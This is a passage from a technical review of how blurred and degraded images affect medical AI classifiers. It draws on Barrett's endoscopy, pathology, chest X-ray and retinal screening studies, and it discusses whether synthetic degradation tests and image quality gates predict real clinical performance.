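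The first of three test sets had 428 ten-second videos that experts recorded in good conditions. A system had to flag neoplasia for at least one continuous second. CADe 1.0 found 87% of the neoplastic videos and CADe 2.0 found 96%, with almost equal specificity (73% and 74%). The newer system's detections also lasted longer. When the required time rose to four seconds, sensitivity was 54% for CADe 1.0 and 82% for CADe 2.0.

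The second set used the same matched design with 122 patients, 48 of them with neoplasia. Many patients contributed several triplets, so each quality level had 119 frames with neoplasia and 277 without.

| Frames | Sensitivity, CADe 1.0 | Sensitivity, CADe 2.0 | Specificity, CADe 1.0 | Specificity, CADe 2.0 | AUC, CADe 1.0 | AUC, CADe 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 93% | 94% | 67% | 82% | 92% | 95% |
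| Moderate | 75% | 82% | 72% | 84% | 79% | 90% |
| Poor | 61% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 75% | 89% |

The two systems found almost the same share of lesions on good frames. On poor frames, CADe 1.0 missed 46 of the 119 and CADe 2.0 missed 26. A test on good frames alone would have shown that CADe 2.0 raised fewer false alarms, but not that it found more neoplasia on poor frames.

CADe 1.0 was trained on about 14 times as many images as the ResNet-50 in the first study, but its sensitivity still fell by 32 points. The comparison is loose because the two systems differ in other ways and were tested on different frames, but it suggests that training on more good images does little to help a network handle poor ones.

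CADe 2.0 was trained on many poor frames, yet as image quality fell, its specificity rose from 82% to 89% and its sensitivity dropped by 16 points. Unfamiliarity with such images therefore can't fully explain its bias towards negative answers. Some lesions had probably become too faint to recognise.

The third test set varied the processor's image-enhancement settings, which don't depend on the endoscopist's skill. All the hospitals used Olympus processors, which can sharpen the picture and adjust its contrast in 16 ways, and doctors often don't know which setting their hospital has chosen. Jong and colleagues used software that reproduces these settings to make 16 versions of the good frames. Over the middle half of the settings, the sensitivity of CADe 1.0 ranged from 81% to 94%, and that of CADe 2.0 from 89% to 92%. The stability of CADe 2.0 is expected because it had trained on images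 with the same settings, but the setting alone made a striking difference to how many lesions CADe 1.0 found.

### What the Barrett's results leave open

Neither study shows how much of the loss came from blur, because each frame received a single grade covering sharpness, lighting, cleaning and expansion. These faults affect images differently. For example, mucus can hide a lesion completely, while moderate blur only softens it. Synthetic tests can vary one fault at a time, although not all do. In *Representation-driven Endoscopic Visual Embedding Alignment for Latent Generation* (2026), each of the 819 degraded Barrett's images has between one and five computed faults.

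People also chose the good, moderate and poor frames by hand. They would tend to pick clear examples of each grade, which may exaggerate the differences. The equal numbers of the three grades also don't reflect how often each occurs in practice.

Even the poor-quality frames came from specialist centres. Jong and colleagues would have preferred images from community hospitals, where most patients with Barrett's oesophagus have their check-ups, but neoplasia is too rare there to collect enough cases. Poor frames from an expert's video may be less degraded than a typical frame from a less practised endoscopist. In their abstract, Jong and colleagues call CADe 2.0 ready for clinical implementation, which is generous given that it missed 22% of the neoplastic frames when quality was poor and had not yet been tested on images from community hospitals.

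The margins of error in the follow-up are probably also too narrow. The published 95% interval for CADe 1.0 on poor frames, 52% to 70%, was calculated as if the 119 frames were independent, but they come from only 48 patients.

Other groups can't easily check the results because the test images are not public. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports that little public material exists. One collection has 384 images, another has 200, and a third has 95 images of Barrett's oesophagus with no record of whether they show neoplasia.

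### Slides scanned more than once

Pathology could provide a cleaner matched test of blur, because a scanner can photograph the same slide at several depths, changing only the focus. Kohlberger, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality*, scanned one lymph node slide at 21 depths, 0.4 micrometres apart. But they used these scans only to check a program that grades focus, and did not run a cancer classifier on them.

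Kohlberger and colleagues tested LYNA, which detects breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, on 128 other slides. The focus program graded every small patch of these slides, and LYNA's AUC was lower on patches with worse focus. The AUC also fell steadily when they blurred all the patches with a disc-shaped kernel.

The first of these results comes from real defocus, but the sharp and blurred patches show different tissue. Fat, for example, is especially prone to poor focus. Some of the difference in AUC may come from the tissue rather than the blur.

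Individual examples include both false negatives and false positives. On one slide, the scanner had left a whole strip out of focus, and LYNA marked the strip as free of tumour. In earlier work, an algorithm had misclassified out-of-focus germinal centres, which are normal lymph node structures, as cancer.

A tissue section is about 5 micrometres thick, more than a scanner can keep in focus at high magnification, so even a good scan leaves some cells blurred. *Z-Stack Scanning can Improve AI Detection of Mitosis* (2025) measured how this affects the detection of dividing cells on slides of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. On average, programs found 60% of the dividing cells with an ordinary scan at one depth and 70% with scans of the same slides at several depths. About 75% of detections were correct in both cases. The task was cell detection rather than image classification,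 but the comparison is matched, and the worse of the two images was a scan of normal quality.

Fanous, Seybold and colleagues (2024), in *BlurryScope enables compact, cost-effective scanning microscopy for HER2 scoring using deep learning*, deliberately accepted real motion blur. Their microscope costs less than $650 in parts and takes pictures without stopping the slide, so every image is blurred. They trained a network on these images to give breast tissue one of the four standard HER2 scores. On samples from 284 new patients, its accuracy was 79.3% after they excluded the 15% of results with the lowest confidence. This was about 8 to 9% lower than the accuracy of a network that used scans of the same slides from a standard machine.

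Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image, so the gap mostly reflects lost information, though the cheap microscope also has lower resolution and more noise. Fanous and colleagues do not report how a network trained on sharp scans performs on smeared ones, which is the situation a clinic faces when its images are worse than the developer's.

They scanned each sample three times, and on average 86.2% of a sample's scores agreed with its most frequent score, so at least a fifth of the samples, and perhaps as many as two-fifths, must have received different scores on different scans. Matched tests need this kind of baseline because a classifier may change its answer between two equally good images. The Barrett's studies did not compare two good frames from the same position.

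Classifiers differ greatly in how much their scores vary between images of the same patient. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* tested a program that looks for a DNA repair defect in bowel cancer, using the same slides on two scanners. The AUC was 0.88 on both, and the scores from the two scanners had a correlation of 0.98. Three other models had substantially lower correlations, including one of 0.70. In ultrasound, where the image depends on how someone holds the probe, *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system* found that a classifier's probability of cancer for the same benign lesion varied less when a robot scanned it than when experts or non-experts did.

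*Multi-Task Learning-Based Immunofluorescence Classification of Kidney Disease* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied Gaussian blur to fluorescence microscopy images of kidney tissue to imitate bad focus, so it is a synthetic test rather than a matched one. Accuracy in distinguishing four kidney diseases fell from 97% to 91%. It recovered to 93% when a network sharpened the images first, and to 94% when that network concentrated on the areas that mattered for classification.

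### Photographs of X-rays, and retinal photographs taken again

Doctors sometimes photograph an X-ray with a phone to get a colleague's opinion, which produces a second, worse image without more radiation. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight chest X-ray classifiers from different developers on phone photographs of 668 X-rays. The photographs come from *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020), which also released synthetic imitations of such photographs.

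All eight classifiers did slightly but significantly worse on the photographs. Average Matthews correlation, the main measure, fell from 0.570 to 0.534, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The largest losses were for an enlarged heart (0.063) and fluid around the lungs (0.049), while results for fluid in the lungs hardly changed. AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.013 for the five findings. An earlier test, *CheXpedition* (2020), also found a small loss in AUC, from 0.924 to 0.916.

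These photographs were fairly good. A physician took them from a computer monitor, not from film on a light box, and was told to hold the phone steady and centre the lungs. The physician had only five seconds for each, so some came out at a slight angle or with glare and wavy interference patterns. The five findings are also large, so by the lesion-contrast calculation they should survive mild blur. The result can't be extended to small nodules or hairline fractures.

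Three of the eight classifiers did significantly worse on photographs of the X-rays than radiologists did on the originals, and the other five did about as well as the radiologists. Because the radiologists didn't read the photographs, the comparison doesn't show whether people handle poor photographs better than the classifiers do.

Retinal clinics can retake a poor photograph. In *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, the DeepDR program checked 5,176 photographs of 1,294 people over 65 as the camera operator took them. It rated 1,487 (28.7%) as too poor, and the operator then took a second photograph of the same part of the same eye. For mild retinopathy, the AUC rose from 0.880 on the first photographs to 0.933 on the second, and sensitivity rose from 78.5% to 87.6%. Theory also predicts a large benefit for mild disease. These figures probably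 understate the difference between a poor and an adequate photograph, because 422 of the second photographs were still too poor. The operator didn't take a third because the camera's flash makes the pupil contract.

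## Whether synthetic results predict results on real images

Matched images are slow to collect and, for some diseases, almost impossible to find in ordinary hospitals, so developers often have only synthetic tests. How much they can rely on these tests depends on what they want to predict.

### Ranking, level and realism

A test with synthetic degradation might support three claims. A ranking claim says which network performs better on poor images. A level claim predicts how accurate a network will be, for instance that its accuracy will fall from 90% to 80% on a clinic's blurred images. A realism claim is that the degraded images look like real images of poor quality.

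A test can be right about ranking and wrong about level, or the reverse. In this invented example, the numbers are percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Network | Synthetic blur | Real blur, clinic 1 | Real blur, clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 10 |

For clinic 1, the synthetic test ranks the networks correctly but overstates both losses by a factor of 2.5. For clinic 2, it predicts the average loss exactly (15 points) but reverses the ranking.

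To show that networks rank in the same order on synthetic and real images, researchers have to score several networks on both. Two networks would come out in the same order by chance half the time, but five would do so only once in 120 times. A network that is better on sharp images will usually be better on poor ones too, so the order of the final scores may agree even if the synthetic defects are nothing like the real ones. Ranking the networks by how much their scores drop from sharp to poor images is therefore a stricter test.

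A level claim can be tested on a single network, but the test requires measuring how much performance the network loses on real poor-quality images, preferably matched ones, and how strong the blur is in clinical images.

To check whether synthetic defects look realistic, researchers can mix images with real and synthetic defects and ask experts to tell them apart, or train a program to do so and test it on new images. If neither does better than guessing, the imitation is good. Even then, a network may respond to faint noise that no expert would notice. But a crude imitation might still harm the same networks that the real defect harms.

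### Endoscopy networks on synthetic and real defects

Jaspers, Boers and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness evaluation of deep neural networks for endoscopic image analysis*, tested the same networks on synthetically degraded images and on real images of lower quality. The team, from Eindhoven and Amsterdam, shares members with the team behind the matched Barrett's tests. They degraded images from two public endoscopy collections and two of their own, within limits calibrated to clinical practice. They also collected 342 real endoscopy images judged by eye to be of lower quality.

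In tests by Jaspers and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 11.6% on the synthetic defects. More advanced architectures and pretraining on unlabelled endoscopy images reduced the fall to 7.7% and also gave the highest performance on the 342 real images. The networks with the best peak performance were not always the most robust.

The methods that did best on synthetic defects also did best on real ones. This is decent evidence that synthetic tests can predict which methods will do best on real images, but not how much performance those methods will lose. The 11.6% is close to the 12 points of AUC that the ordinary Barrett's system lost on poor frames, but the two figures come from different tasks and measures, and the same system lost only 3 points on moderate frames.

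The matched Barrett's frames seem to contradict the ranking as well. Endoscopy pretraining alone and a new architecture alone each increased the drop in AUC from good to poor frames, to 19 and 20 points respectively. Yet Jong and colleagues write that, in their group's preliminary experiments, pretraining on the same collection had made networks more robust to simulated lens blur, motion blur and bad lighting.

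Part of the contradiction arises because one result is a score and the other is a drop in score. Jaspers and colleagues report which methods performed best on the 342 real images, not which lost the least performance. Judged by score, pretraining also did better on the poor-quality Barrett's frames, though not significantly (p = 0.14). Its drop was larger only because its score on good frames was so high.

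This can't explain the result for the hybrid architecture, which had a significantly lower AUC than the ordinary system on poor frames (64%, p = 0.005). But the 2024 improvement came from combining advanced architectures with pretraining, and the Barrett's study tested each alone. Its hybrid architecture also had only about 1,100 training images. An Eindhoven thesis, *Design of a Robust and High-Performance CNN-Transformer Framework for GI Endoscopic Imaging*, compares convolutional networks and transformers on three endoscopy tasks and examines the effect of training set size. This kind of experiment could test whether the lower AUC was due to too little training data.

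On the moderate-quality Barrett's frames, too, the drop was larger with pretraining alone (5 points) and with the new architecture alone (6 points) than in the ordinary system (3 points). This makes it less likely that the results on the poor frames arose simply because those frames were worse than anything in the synthetic test.

It is also possible that pretraining helps with problems software can imitate, such as blur and poor lighting, but not with others, such as mucus or a half-collapsed oesophagus. The published results can't show whether this is true, because each Barrett's frame has only one grade for overall quality. Researchers could test it by blurring and darkening the good frames with software, running all five Barrett's systems on them, and comparing each system's drop in performance with its drop on the real moderate and poor frames.

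I think most of the disagreement about pretraining comes from the difference between score and drop in score, and that the architecture result reflects small training sets more than synthetic defects.

### MedQ-Deg and its real images

The MedQ-Deg benchmark checks both realism and ranking. Liu and colleagues tested 40 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. The set has 24,894 question-answer pairs and covers seven imaging types and 18 kinds of degradation, each at a mild and a severe level.

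To check whether the simulated defects were realistic, researchers used BioMedCLIP to turn 2,000 images with simulated defects and 2,000 with real ones into lists of numbers, one per image. They plotted the lists in two dimensions with t-SNE, which aims to keep similar images close together. The plot has a cluster for each imaging type, and simulated and real images overlap within each cluster.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models questions about 2,000 real degraded images. The models ranked in much the same order whether the defects were mild or severe, simulated or real, with only a few swaps between adjacent models. They conclude that scores on simulated defects reliably predict rankings on real clinical images.

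The plot is weak support for this. BioMedCLIP learned to match images with written descriptions, which rarely mention slight blur, so its numbers may hardly change when an image gets worse. If so, clean images would fall in the same clusters, and the overlap would show only that the images are of the same type, such as CT scans. Adding clean images to the plot would test this. Also, t-SNE has to discard most of the information in the lists to plot them in two dimensions, so two groups that overlap on the plot may be easy to separate using the original numbers. A program trained to separate real from simulated images using the full lists would be a fairer test.

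The rankings have a different weakness. The models' accuracy on clean images ranges from 43% to 74%, while severe defects lower each model's accuracy by only 3 to 9 points. In the published figures for the 40 models, accuracy on clean images and accuracy under severe degradation have a correlation of 0.98, so a ranking on clean images would predict the ranking on degraded ones almost perfectly. The rankings under simulated and real defects may therefore agree mainly because strong models answer more questions correctly.

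Models with similar accuracy on clean images would make a better test. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were 67.0% and 66.0% accurate on clean images, but under severe degradation GPT-4o lost 7.3 points and GPT-4.1 lost 4.0. If GPT-4o also lost more on real poor-quality images, and other closely matched pairs showed the same pattern, the benchmark would have predicted differences on real images that clean accuracy could not.

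Liu and colleagues also do not make clear which ranking they compared. They describe GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as dominant under all four conditions, but in their table of overall accuracy, GPT-5 ranks sixth at both levels of degradation, behind InternVL3 and four other models. The comparison must cover only some of the models or use a different average.

Only 470 of the benchmark's roughly 20,600 degraded items (2.3%) have Gaussian blur and another 2,820 have motion blur, so it provides less evidence about blur than its size suggests.

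### Street scenes in snow, fog and darkness

The clearest test of synthetic defects comes from outside medicine. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of good-weather photographs from German and nearby cities, and scored them on synthetic and real degraded images. For the synthetic images, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C defects to Cityscapes photographs at severity level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The real images came from ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

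The score was the overlap between predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over classes. The table shows how well the networks' synthetic scores correlated with their real ones. The last column is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in real scores that the synthetic scores account for.

| Synthetic defect | Real condition | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
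| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Each network's worst score on any of the 15 defects predicted its real score slightly better than its average did.

The result for snow shows that a synthetic defect can be useful for ranking networks even if it doesn't look real. Agnihotri and colleagues note that people can easily see the difference between the synthetic snow and the photographs. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the brightness defect in ImageNet-C makes a photograph brighter, not darker.

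Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their case, even for rankings, when they conclude that synthetic defects are a reliable proxy and so researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. The average over 15 synthetic defects leaves over 40% of the variation in real scores unexplained, and a developer who tested only on synthetic fog would have learned very little about performance in real fog.

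Their results also can't show that accuracy on synthetic snow matches accuracy on real snow. The correlation would still be 0.867 if every network scored 20 points lower on real snow.

The objection about unequal models applies here too, because good networks will tend to do well on both collections. But it is weaker here than for MedQ-Deg, because if general ability alone explained the correlations, those for fog and night should also have been high.

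Four of the 15 synthetic defects are blurs, but ACDC has no category of blurred photographs, so the study doesn't show whether synthetic blur predicts results on real blur. Synthetic snow predicts the effect of real snow well, but synthetic fog predicts the effect of real fog badly. Each synthetic defect used on medical images therefore needs its own comparison with the real one. Gaussian blur, for example, might predict the effect of defocus well or badly.

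### Same appearance, different cause

The taxonomy by Becker and colleagues is one way to judge in advance which comparisons are likely to hold. It classifies each defect by the stage at which it arises and by its visible effect. The stages are the surroundings, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing, and transmission or system faults. The 11 kinds of visible effect include noise, blur, compression and wrong exposure.

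Defocus, motion blur and smoothing by the camera's software all look like blur but arise at different stages of producing an image. Defocus arises in the lens and depends on the aperture and the distance to each part of the scene. Motion blur depends on how far things move while the shutter is open. Software smoothing happens during processing and is often the same across the whole image. Gaussian blur applied to a finished image most closely resembles this smoothing, although researchers usually intend it to represent defocus or movement.

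Becker and colleagues also compared software packages that use the same names for image defects. A standard robustness benchmark and a set designed for research on perceived quality both include "Gaussian blur" with five levels, but the blur strength at each level differs. Level 3 of a defect could be barely measurable in one package and severe in another. A higher level may also be milder than a lower one. On everyday photographs, frosted-glass blur in the ImageNet-C code had a PSNR of 20.9 dB at level 3 and 21.3 dB at level 4, so level 4 was slightly milder by this measure.

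Becker and colleagues ran object detectors on 5,000 everyday photographs with three types of defects: ImageNet-C defects, perceptual defects, and simulated camera and system failures. The ImageNet-C defects generally reduced performance more than the perceptual defects at the same nominal level. The simulated failures sometimes made performance collapse abruptly, which the usual defects don't reproduce.

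Becker and colleagues did not test whether synthetic degradation predicts real results better when it matches the cause of the real defect. Testing with motion blur rather than Gaussian blur seems sensible for a hospital whose X-rays suffer from patient movement, but the frost result is a reason not to assume that matching the cause improves prediction. Becker and colleagues describe the taxonomy as an aid to interpretation that simplifies defects with mixed causes. Most poor endoscopy frames have such defects, since they may be blurred, dim and dirty at once.

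### Why synthetic and real results can differ

#### Blur that varies across the image

Synthetic blur is usually uniform across an image, while real blur often affects only part of it. Suppose a network detects a lesion as long as at least 40% of its contrast remains. By the earlier formula, a lesion with s = 2 pixels keeps 50% of its contrast at σ = 2 and 20% at σ = 4. With uniform blur, the network would therefore detect every lesion of this size at σ = 2 and none at σ = 4.

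Now suppose half of the image is sharp and the other half has σ = 4. If lesions are placed at random, the network misses half of the patients with one lesion but only one in eight of those with three, because it misses a patient only when every lesion lies in the blurred half. Uniform blur can't produce these results because it hides either every such lesion or none. A test with uniform blur would therefore suggest that the number of lesions doesn't matter, although it could matter a great deal under real blur.

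#### Defects that occur together

Most benchmarks apply one defect at a time, but the losses from single defects can't simply be added to predict the loss from several at once. Suppose a lesion differs from its surroundings by 20 grey levels, and a network needs a difference of 8 to detect it. If blur and dim light each halve the contrast, either one alone leaves 10 levels, and the network still detects the lesion. Both together leave only 5 levels, and the network misses it. A benchmark that tested blur and dim light separately would find no loss.

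The order of the defects can also matter. Becker and colleagues note that when blur follows noise, one effect can visually mask the other, and they recommend recording the order in any test that combines defects.

#### Blur added after the camera's own processing

Synthetic blur is applied after the camera has processed the image, so it smooths away noise and the artifacts of sharpening and compression, which a naturally blurred image would still contain. The network then receives an unusually smooth image, which may be easier or harder to classify than a naturally blurred one.

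Synthetic blur also differs from lens blur when software averages stored pixel values, because cameras usually store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more steps. If a lens blurs fine black and white stripes into an even grey, each pixel receives half of the full light, which a typical camera stores as about 186 on the scale from 0 to 255. Software that blurs the stored stripes averages 0 and 255 and gets 128. The error is small where neighbouring pixels are similar, but large around bright reflections, which are common on the wet surfaces in endoscopy.

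#### Labels for disease that nobody can see

A synthetically degraded test set keeps the diagnosis made from the sharp image. In many real collections, experts grade the poor images as they are or leave them out. This difference can produce very different results for the same network and the same blur.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease, blur hides every sign of it in 20 of them, and the network finds all the cases that are still visible. On a synthetic test set, its sensitivity is 80%. If experts graded the real blurred images without seeing sharp ones, they would either label those 20 patients healthy or exclude their images as unreadable. In both cases, the network's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

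The synthetic figure is the better estimate of how many patients the network would miss, but the figure that excludes the 20 patients is a fairer measure of the network, since nobody could have diagnosed them from those images. Researchers who compare a synthetic test with a real one should first check that both include such images or both exclude them.

The four mechanisms don't all bias the result in the same direction. Testing defects one at a time tends to understate the real loss in performance, while keeping the original labels makes the synthetic loss look larger than the loss on a collection graded from the poor images themselves. No fixed factor can therefore convert a synthetic loss into a real one.

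### How to make synthetic tests more predictive

One remedy is to simulate the physics of the scanner. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the slice from them. For MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues imitated low-dose scans by adding noise to these measurements. They also imitated scans that reduce radiation by recording fewer angles, which produces artefacts across the whole slice. For MRI, they imitated faster scans by removing part of the frequency measurements from which the scanner builds its image. Adding the defects before reconstruction, where they arise in real scans, produces patterns that blurring or adding noise to the finished image would not.

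They are still approximations, because the benchmark starts from images in public question sets. A scanner has already processed these images, so the software has to calculate artificial recordings from them.

Across the 40 models, artefacts of this physical kind (together with two kinds of stain on pathology slides) lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 3.0 for blur and low resolution. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' general training images contained no such artefacts. The difference could also come from the test questions, since the artefacts apply only to CT, MRI and pathology, while blur and low resolution apply to every imaging type.

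Another remedy is to calibrate the strength of each defect. For every defect in MedQ-Deg, three radiologists viewed a continuous range of strengths and chose two levels. The mild level was the highest strength that left the diagnostic features intact, and the severe level was the point at which diagnosis was difficult but still possible. The radiologists also reviewed the resulting images and discarded 8.3% of the image-question pairs, for instance because the defect had removed the features needed for the answer or doesn't occur in that kind of imaging. This largely solves the problem of defects that hide the disease, but the benchmark therefore can't show how often blur makes a diagnosis impossible.

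Calibration by radiologists makes the levels of different defects more comparable, but it does not show how often each level occurs in a clinic. Estimates of how much performance a model would lose there depend heavily on those frequencies. The 40 models lost an average of 1.2 points at the mild level and 5.8 at the severe level, so a hospital whose poor images were mostly mild would see about a fifth of the loss of one whose poor images were mostly severe.

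Developers could instead calibrate the blur on a clinic's own images. They would measure how sharp the edges are in its poor images, and find the σ that makes its good images from the same machine equally soft. Suppose 60% of the poor images match σ = 1, 30% match σ = 2 and 10% match σ = 3, and the network's accuracy at these strengths is 88%, 80% and 70% in the synthetic test. The predicted accuracy on the poor images is then

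0.6 × 88% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 83.8%

If the network were 77% accurate on the real poor images, the synthetic test would have missed about 7 percentage points of the drop in accuracy. The cause could be another image defect, a different shape of blur, or a difference between the patients. Matched images would come from the same patients, so only another defect or a different shape of blur could explain the gap.

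## Low-quality scans in clinical use

The harm from poor images depends on how the clinic handles them as well as on the classifier. Staff can retake a bad photograph, software can reject it, and a nurse can refer the patient to a specialist. Most of the field evidence comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, where nurses or technicians often take the photographs and a program grades them on the spot.

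### Google's system in Thailand

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's diabetic retinopathy system. The nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly and in poor light. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the system rejected over a fifth of the images. The clinics told those patients to come back, which was hard for people who could not take another day off work or travel easily. Retakes were slow because each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

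Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that the study team at first automatically referred every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. The team then changed the process so that eye specialists first reviewed the image with the patient's records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey.

A later, larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients, 31.5% of whom needed a referral for eye disease, low vision or ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that 8% to 39% of images in that study were rejected, a range that probably reflects differences between sites.

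### Rejection rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report very different rejection rates. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues ran two programs, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on photographs of 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre (*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, 2025). Brant, Singh and colleagues checked a sample of 4,537 photographs from ARDA, a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 people (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues tested a commercial program at a health centre in Punjab (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025).

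Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) studied ten Danish general practices in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. The program in their study, RetinaLyze, is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier than a deep network. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* covers the program EyeArt in a Spanish screening service.

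| Study | Counted by | Rejected by the program | Rejected by human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, IDx-DR | Patient | 25.5% | – |
| India, ARDA | Image | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Punjab | Eye | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Denmark, RetinaLyze | Image | 0% | 18.6% |
| Spain, EyeArt | Image | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the studies count different things. If a program needs four usable images of each patient and 5% of images fail at random, about 19% of patients will have at least one failure. Retakes and pupil-widening drops also affect the rates. In India, staff took up to three photographs of each eye and then used drops if none was good enough, while the German centre used no drops.

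The camera alone does not explain the differences, because nearly all the German photographs and all the Spanish ones were taken with the same model, without pupil-dilating drops. The programs' standards differed, and the patients, lighting and staff may have too. IDx-DR gave no grade for 25.5% of the German patients, while RetCAD flagged poor images in only 7.0% and graded even those. A rejection rate therefore partly depends on how cautious the developer chose to be.

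### Accuracy on gradable images and on all patients

Studies often report accuracy only for the images the program could grade. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies excluded ungradable images. Excluding these images can make a program look much better than it would to a clinic that has to deal with every patient.

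Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. The program rejects the images of 150 people as ungradable, and 30 of these people (20%) have the disease. Among the other 850, 70 (8%) have it. The program finds 63 of these 70 and wrongly flags 78 of the 780 healthy people, so its sensitivity and specificity on gradable images are both 90%.

The result for all 1,000 people depends on what happens to the 150. The table assumes that everyone the program flags sees a specialist.

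| What happens to the 150 | Diseased people who reach a specialist | Healthy people who see a specialist needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 63 of 70 (90%) | 78 of 780 (10%) |
| The clinic sends them home | 63 of 100 (63%) | 78 of 900 (9%) |
| The clinic refers them and half attend | 78 of 100 (78%) | 138 of 900 (15%) |
| The clinic refers them and all attend | 93 of 100 (93%) | 198 of 900 (22%) |

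Referral is the safe choice only if patients attend. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues tried to follow up 64 people whom the program had referred for suspected disease, and confirmed that nine had seen an ophthalmologist. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Someone told only that a photograph was unclear may have even less reason to travel.

The German study shows the same effect in real patients. IDx-DR detected 90.2% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy among the patients it could grade, but only 52.7% among all patients. Its specificity was also lower among all patients, at 56.9% compared with 83.0% among those it could grade.

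Poschkamp and colleagues counted each patient without a result as an error, meaning a missed case if the patient was diseased and a false alarm if healthy. A clinic that handled all these patients the same way would make only one of these kinds of error among them. The study's figures imply that sending them all home would give a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 88%. Referring them all would give 94% and 57%, if everyone attended. The clinic would then refer 900 patients, 571 of them only because they had no result.

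Disease was more common among those 571 patients (130 cases, or 23%) than among the 1,145 with a result (183 cases, or 16%). Most of this difference came from 98 patients for whom staff could not get any image. The published sensitivities imply that about 46 of them (47%) had moderate or worse retinopathy. Among the other 473, whose photographs IDx-DR rejected or whose sets were incomplete, the share was about 18%. A study that includes only patients with images would miss the 98, even if it counted every rejected photograph.

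### How a quality gate works

A quality gate gives each image a quality score and compares it with a threshold. Images above the threshold go to the classifier. For the rest, the software prompts staff to take a new image or refer the patient. A stricter threshold keeps more bad images from reaching the classifier but leaves more patients without a result. Brant and colleagues say that the developers set ARDA's gate to favour diagnostic accuracy, and that a hospital could in principle choose differently.

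In *Automated Disease Detection in Gastroscopy Videos Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to separate blurred from clear frames, using 348 blurred and 292 clear examples picked by hand. It was 94.7% accurate on 229 test images. They then raised its threshold to 0.7 so that it removed only very blurred frames and passed slightly blurred ones to the disease classifier. Because some bad frames still got through, they also took a majority vote over recent frames. Discarding frames and voting over several of them add little delay in video, since another frame arrives in a fraction of a second.

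#### Chest X-rays from 39 centres

Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built a toolset called AutoQC using data from 39 centres in seven countries. It standardises brightness, removes text, crops borders, scores image quality and marks doubtful X-rays for a person to review.

The quality score had a specificity of 96.7%, so it rarely rejected a good X-ray, but its sensitivity for poor ones was only 34.0%. It failed to detect scratches and missing pixels, which were especially common in one of the test collections. When Selby and colleagues excluded images with these faults, sensitivity rose to 100% (95% confidence interval 97% to 100%). The remaining faults included blur, low contrast and excessive sharpness.

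The 100% figure excludes the faults that the score failed to detect, so it shows which faults the tool covers rather than how well it would work on a new collection. It is still encouraging for blur. AutoQC is meant to clean up collections before developers train a network, and it took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors. A live check in an X-ray room would need to be faster, and someone would have to weigh each retake against the extra radiation.

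#### A filter for Barrett's endoscopy

The group behind the matched Barrett's studies has also tested a system that filters out low-quality frames before they reach a cancer detector. In *The development and ex vivo evaluation of a computer-aided quality control system* (2025), Jong, Jaspers and colleagues trained three networks on 7,463 images from 359 patients. The first grades clarity, including blur and lighting, from 1 to 5. The second checks whether the oesophagus is open, and the third checks whether its lining is clean. The detector receives only frames that pass all three checks.

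They ran the detector with and without the filter on 1,513 recorded frames chosen to cover a wide range of quality. The filter excluded 640 of them. With the filter, sensitivity rose from 82.2% to 89.9% and AUC from 87.2% to 91.4%, while specificity stayed at 74.7%.

These gains describe only the frames that the filter kept. Of the 956 frames that showed neoplasia, the filter removed 442. The published percentages imply the following counts:

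| Frames with neoplasia | Detector found it | Detector missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the filter | 462 | 52 |
| Removed by the filter | 324 | 118 |

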